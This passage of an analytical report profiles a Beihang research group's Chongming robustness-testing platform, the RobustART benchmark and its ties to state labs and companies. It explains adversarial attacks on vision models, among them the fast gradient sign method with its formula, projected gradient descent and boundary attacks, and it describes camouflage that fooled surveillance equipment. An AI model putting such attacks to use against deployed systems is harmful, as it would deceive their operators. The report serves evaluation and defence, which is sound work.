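Liu Aishan, Wang Jiakai and Qin Haotong bring the total to six. The two who worked mainly on attacks and defences took posts at state institutions in Beijing, while the four who worked on compression went to companies or universities abroad. Their research topics may have affected where they went, since any firm that runs large models wants to run them more cheaply. But six people from more than a decade of teaching are too few to show this.

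The size of the group is also unknown. There seems to be no complete, current list of members, and the group's boundaries are unclear because colleagues such as Guo Jinyang, who has a separate team, share members with it. Half of Guo's team is shared in this way. Documents from 2024 or later list ten doctoral and master's students under Liu Xianglong, six of whom appear on Guo's list.

The real number is probably well above ten. Liu Aishan also recruits students but doesn't publish a comparable list, so the count is likely to miss more people in security than in compression. It also leaves out Xiao Yisong, Ying Zonghao and Zhang Yaoyuan, the last two of whom led the group's 2025 papers on household robots and selfish choices.

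## Evaluation platforms, national laboratories and companies

Liu Xianglong's group has turned much of its research on attacks into software that others can use to test their own models. The group calls the software Chongming (重明) in Chinese and AISafety in English. Its documentation carries a copyright notice from DIG (2020), the group's name for itself. According to the project description, the wider aim was to create an open-source AI community, and Chongming was the part for testing and protecting models.

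### How Chongming tests a model

A user starts by choosing a model. According to the platform's guide to models, this can be a test model that comes with the platform or one the user uploads. Other parts of the documentation cover datasets, attacks, evaluation algorithms and defences.

The next step is to alter the test data so that the model is more likely to fail. Some alterations are ordinary noise, such as blur or snow. Others are adversarial attacks, and Liu Xianglong (2021) explained the standard ones in a July lecture. The fast gradient sign method works out which way to change each pixel x to increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε:

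x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back within the limit whenever the total change exceeds it. It is slower, but Liu Xianglong called it the strongest attack. Both are white-box attacks, which rely on full knowledge of the model. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. The boundary attack, for example, starts with an image so distorted that the model misclassifies it, then uses many queries to reduce the distortion while keeping the classification wrong.

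In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), Guo Jun, Bao Wei and colleagues propose 23 measures of robustness and run them on an open-source platform, probably Chongming. They argue that most researchers report only accuracy or the attack's success rate, which is why defences that look strong soon fail.

| Measure | What it records | Better result | Needs access to the model's internals |
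|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | How much of the neurons' normal range the test exercises | Higher | Yes |
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered images the model gets right | Higher | No |
| White-box adversarial accuracy | Share of attacked images the model gets wrong | Lower | Yes |
| Black-box adversarial accuracy | Share of attacked images the model gets right | Higher | No |
| Noise tolerance estimation | Lead of the wrong answer over the runner-up | Lower | Yes |
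| Relative corruption error | Extra errors that noise causes | Lower | No |

Neuron coverage assesses the test rather than the model. The researchers record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divide the range between them into 100 sections. Coverage is the share of all sections that the test images reach. In a network with 1,000 neurons, a test that reaches 60,000 of the 100,000 sections scores 60%. A low score means the test left much of the network's behaviour unexamined, but a test can score high and still miss faults.

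Relative corruption error measures how much image corruption adds to a model's error rate on clean images. Suppose a model gets 5% of clean images wrong, and 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% wrong as snow gets heavier. Its average error in snow is 20%, so its relative error is 15 percentage points. Unlike the original version of the measure, the one Guo Jun and colleagues use doesn't include a comparison with a baseline model, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

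White-box and black-box adversarial accuracy are easy to misread because, as Guo Jun and colleagues define them, a high score is bad for the first and good for the second. Any report that prints them side by side needs to explain this.

The researchers tested the measures on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Some defences with high adversarial accuracy did poorly on the more demanding measures, so the researchers recommend testing with several kinds of attack and with noise.

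More than half of the measures need white-box access. A company that lets testers send queries but keeps its model private can therefore get only a partial evaluation, without neuron coverage or the strongest attacks.

The last step is a report that the group describes as explainable. The group doesn't list the report's contents, but the measures above would naturally be its main part.

By the group's count, Chongming has more than 20 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of noise and more than 30 evaluation algorithms in five broad classes. It covers more than 60 vision models and more than 30 language models. The group gives no figure for speech models, although speech recognition was one of three areas in which the project planned demonstrations. The group can also test physical attacks, such as vehicle camouflage, in a simulated 3D environment.

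Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can overstate its robustness. Liu Xianglong's lecture covers a 2018 result by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who showed that some defences only hide the gradients that standard attacks need. A model with such a defence looks robust until someone designs an attack for it. A good score on Chongming is therefore evidence that a model resists known attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

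### Evidence of official use

The group says Chongming is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's platform for testing AI algorithms, and that the software also supports evaluations for the ministry's open competitions, in which organisations apply to solve technical problems the ministry has published. The group reports having tested algorithms and systems from 15 leading AI companies. It says the funding came from the AI programme of Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a set of large state research projects.

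Neither the ministry nor the companies seem to have publicly confirmed this, and the group doesn't name the 15. Some indirect evidence makes the link to the ministry plausible. Bao Wei and Dong Jian, two of the evaluation framework's ten authors, were at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the ministry. Dong was also affiliated with Beihang's state key laboratory. The project was part of a larger plan that included work on a basic platform and on key applications, which would also fit a big state grant.

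Even if the number of companies is accurate, it is hard to interpret because the group doesn't specify what that work involves. An evaluation could be anything from an afternoon's run of standard attacks to a long audit with full access to the model.

The group says that Chongming was among the winners of the first awards for excellent open-source projects from OpenI, an open-source AI community. OpenI says its platform, hosted by Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, offers developers tools for code, data and testing, and free computing power from centres across China. The award isn't fully independent, because Liu Xianglong's 2021 lecture lists him as a member of OpenI's TPC, probably its technical committee, though there is no evidence that he took part in the decision.

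Chongming is now one of several AI safety evaluation efforts in China. A research centre under the industry ministry has recruited companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark, on the grounds that current frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance (BIIA, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the same ministry, invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Beijing also has its own data and AI security testing centre (Beijing government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026).

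The FlagSafe platform is closer to the group's current research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released it in May 2026 with Beihang and other institutions, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). It combines research on attacking large models, defending them and examining their internal workings. The group probably contributed to Beihang's part, since it studies jailbreaks, but the announcement names the university and not the group. The US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List in March 2025.

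### RobustART

Chongming tests one model at a time, while RobustART, a benchmark the group released in September 2021, compares families of network designs. Its first author, Tang Shiyu, was one of the master's students on Chongming's early team, and the second author was Gong Ruihao of SenseTime.

An early version covered 44 hand-designed architectures (later 49), more than 1,200 networks found by automated search, and more than ten training techniques, such as the use of extra data. The researchers tested the networks on ImageNet with adversarial attacks, natural noise and what they call system noise, which comes from differences between programs that decode or resize images. For example, a network trained on images processed by one program may run on a phone that uses another, so the same photograph reaches it with slightly different pixels.

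The main result was that the most robust design depends on the threat. Among networks of similar size and training, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, were the most robust to natural and system noise. Transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part, came next, followed by MLP-Mixers, a simpler design. Transformers were the most robust to adversarial attacks, and convolutional networks were the least. Making some lightweight networks larger or training them on more data did not improve their robustness.

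A company worried about rain on a camera lens might therefore reasonably choose a different network from one worried about attackers. The result is also a reason not to give a model a single robustness score. Guo Jun and colleagues, including Liu Xianglong and others who also wrote RobustART, point out a limitation of the benchmark in their paper on the 23 measures, which is that it uses only accuracy.

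Later, in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested all 6,466 distinct networks in one standard search space, more than five times the number of searched networks in RobustART. They used networks trained the same way, so that differences in robustness would come from the design. Because they tested every network, other researchers can check whether an automated search finds the most robust one. In *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, Peng and colleagues studied how depth, width and other design choices affect resistance to attack. They credit RobustART as the first comprehensive benchmark of architectures and training techniques on ImageNet variants.

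RobustART's rankings are now mostly of historical interest. They cover image classifiers from 2021 and earlier, and can't show whether a model that also processes text or controls a robot will follow a dangerous instruction.

### Zhongguancun Laboratory and the joint doctorate

Zhongguancun Laboratory is a national laboratory in Beijing that works on computer networks and security. Its clearest link to the group is Wang Jiakai, the former student who now works there.

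The laboratory and Beihang also run a joint engineering doctorate. One student, who has a first degree in information security from Beihang, began the doctorate in electronic information in September 2023 under Liu Xianglong, Wang Yazhe and Wang Jiakai. The student works on defending vision models against adversarial examples, the same field as the group's security work, and by autumn 2024 had a paper at CVPR and a National Scholarship.

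It isn't clear how students divide their time between the two institutions, but a similar programme gives some idea. The University of Science and Technology Beijing runs a joint doctorate with Taihang Laboratory, a state institution in Chengdu that works on aircraft engines. For 2026 the university is offering one place on the course, which normally lasts four years (北京科技大学, 2025). The student takes classes at the university, usually for no more than a year, and then works at the laboratory on its major projects. Each institution provides a supervisor, and the student isn't tied to a particular employer afterwards.

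If Beihang's programme works the same way, its students do most of their research inside the national laboratory. The state would then influence the group's work through the choice of doctoral projects as well as grants. This is an inference from a programme in another field, and Zhongguancun Laboratory may give its students more freedom.

### Company ties

SenseTime is the group's closest documented industry partner. Gong Ruihao and Liu Xianglong wrote *Differentiable Soft Quantization* in 2019, and RobustART followed in 2021. Both papers address practical problems for a company that sells vision software, namely running networks on cheap hardware and keeping them accurate when the surrounding software changes. There is no evidence that SenseTime pays the group.

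The group's links with Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group are mostly through students. Tencent's Rhino-Bird Elite Program supported Liu Aishan's internship in 2019, which is the closest thing to company funding in the group's public record. Huawei appears only as the maker of a product the group attacked. A dash in the table means no tie is documented, though one may exist.

| Company | Joint papers | Students | Products the group attacked | US Entity List |
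|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | From 2019 | — | — | Since October 2019 |
| Tencent | — | Internships of Liu Aishan and Qin Haotong | — | Not listed in early 2025 |
| Ant Group | — | Job offer to He Changyi | — | Not listed in early 2025 |
| Alibaba | — | Hired Chen Hong | Taobao shopping app | Not listed in early 2025 |
| Huawei | — | — | Surveillance equipment | Since May 2019 |
| Hikvision | — | — | Surveillance equipment | Since October 2019 |

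Tencent has been on a separate Pentagon list, of companies that the department links to China's military, since January 2025.

The Entity List doesn't stop Beihang and SenseTime from writing papers together, but it could matter if they shared equipment. Because Beihang is on the list, transferring an item covered by US export rules to the university can require a US licence, even within China.

### Testing a partner's products

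A group that tests companies' products while writing papers with companies and sending them its students has a possible conflict of interest. After a harsh report, it could lose a co-author, a source of data or jobs for its graduates. The pressure to be lenient is greater if the company also pays for the test. The group doesn't disclose whether any of the 15 companies paid, or whether SenseTime was one of them.

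The group appears willing to embarrass large companies. In his lecture, Liu Xianglong shows adversarial patches fooling the shopping apps of two large retailers, Taobao and JD, and an attack on surveillance equipment from Huawei and Hikvision. For the surveillance attack, the researchers designed a vehicle camouflage that draws the model's attention away from the vehicle but looks like ordinary decoration to people. The attack on Taobao evidently didn't stop its owner, Alibaba, from later hiring one of the group's graduates.

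But none of those four products belongs to SenseTime, the partner with the most to lose from a bad result. Academic attacks and commissioned tests also involve different incentives, because researchers gain a publication when an attack works, while a company that commissions a test usually hopes to pass.

The main safeguard is that Chongming's core code is open source, so anyone can inspect the tests and rerun them on a public model. This helps much less with a company's private model, because outsiders have neither the model nor the results. There seems to be no published rule against researchers testing a co-author's product, and no public results for the 15 companies. Naming the companies, disclosing who paid and publishing the model version and settings for each test would make the group's evaluations much easier to trust.
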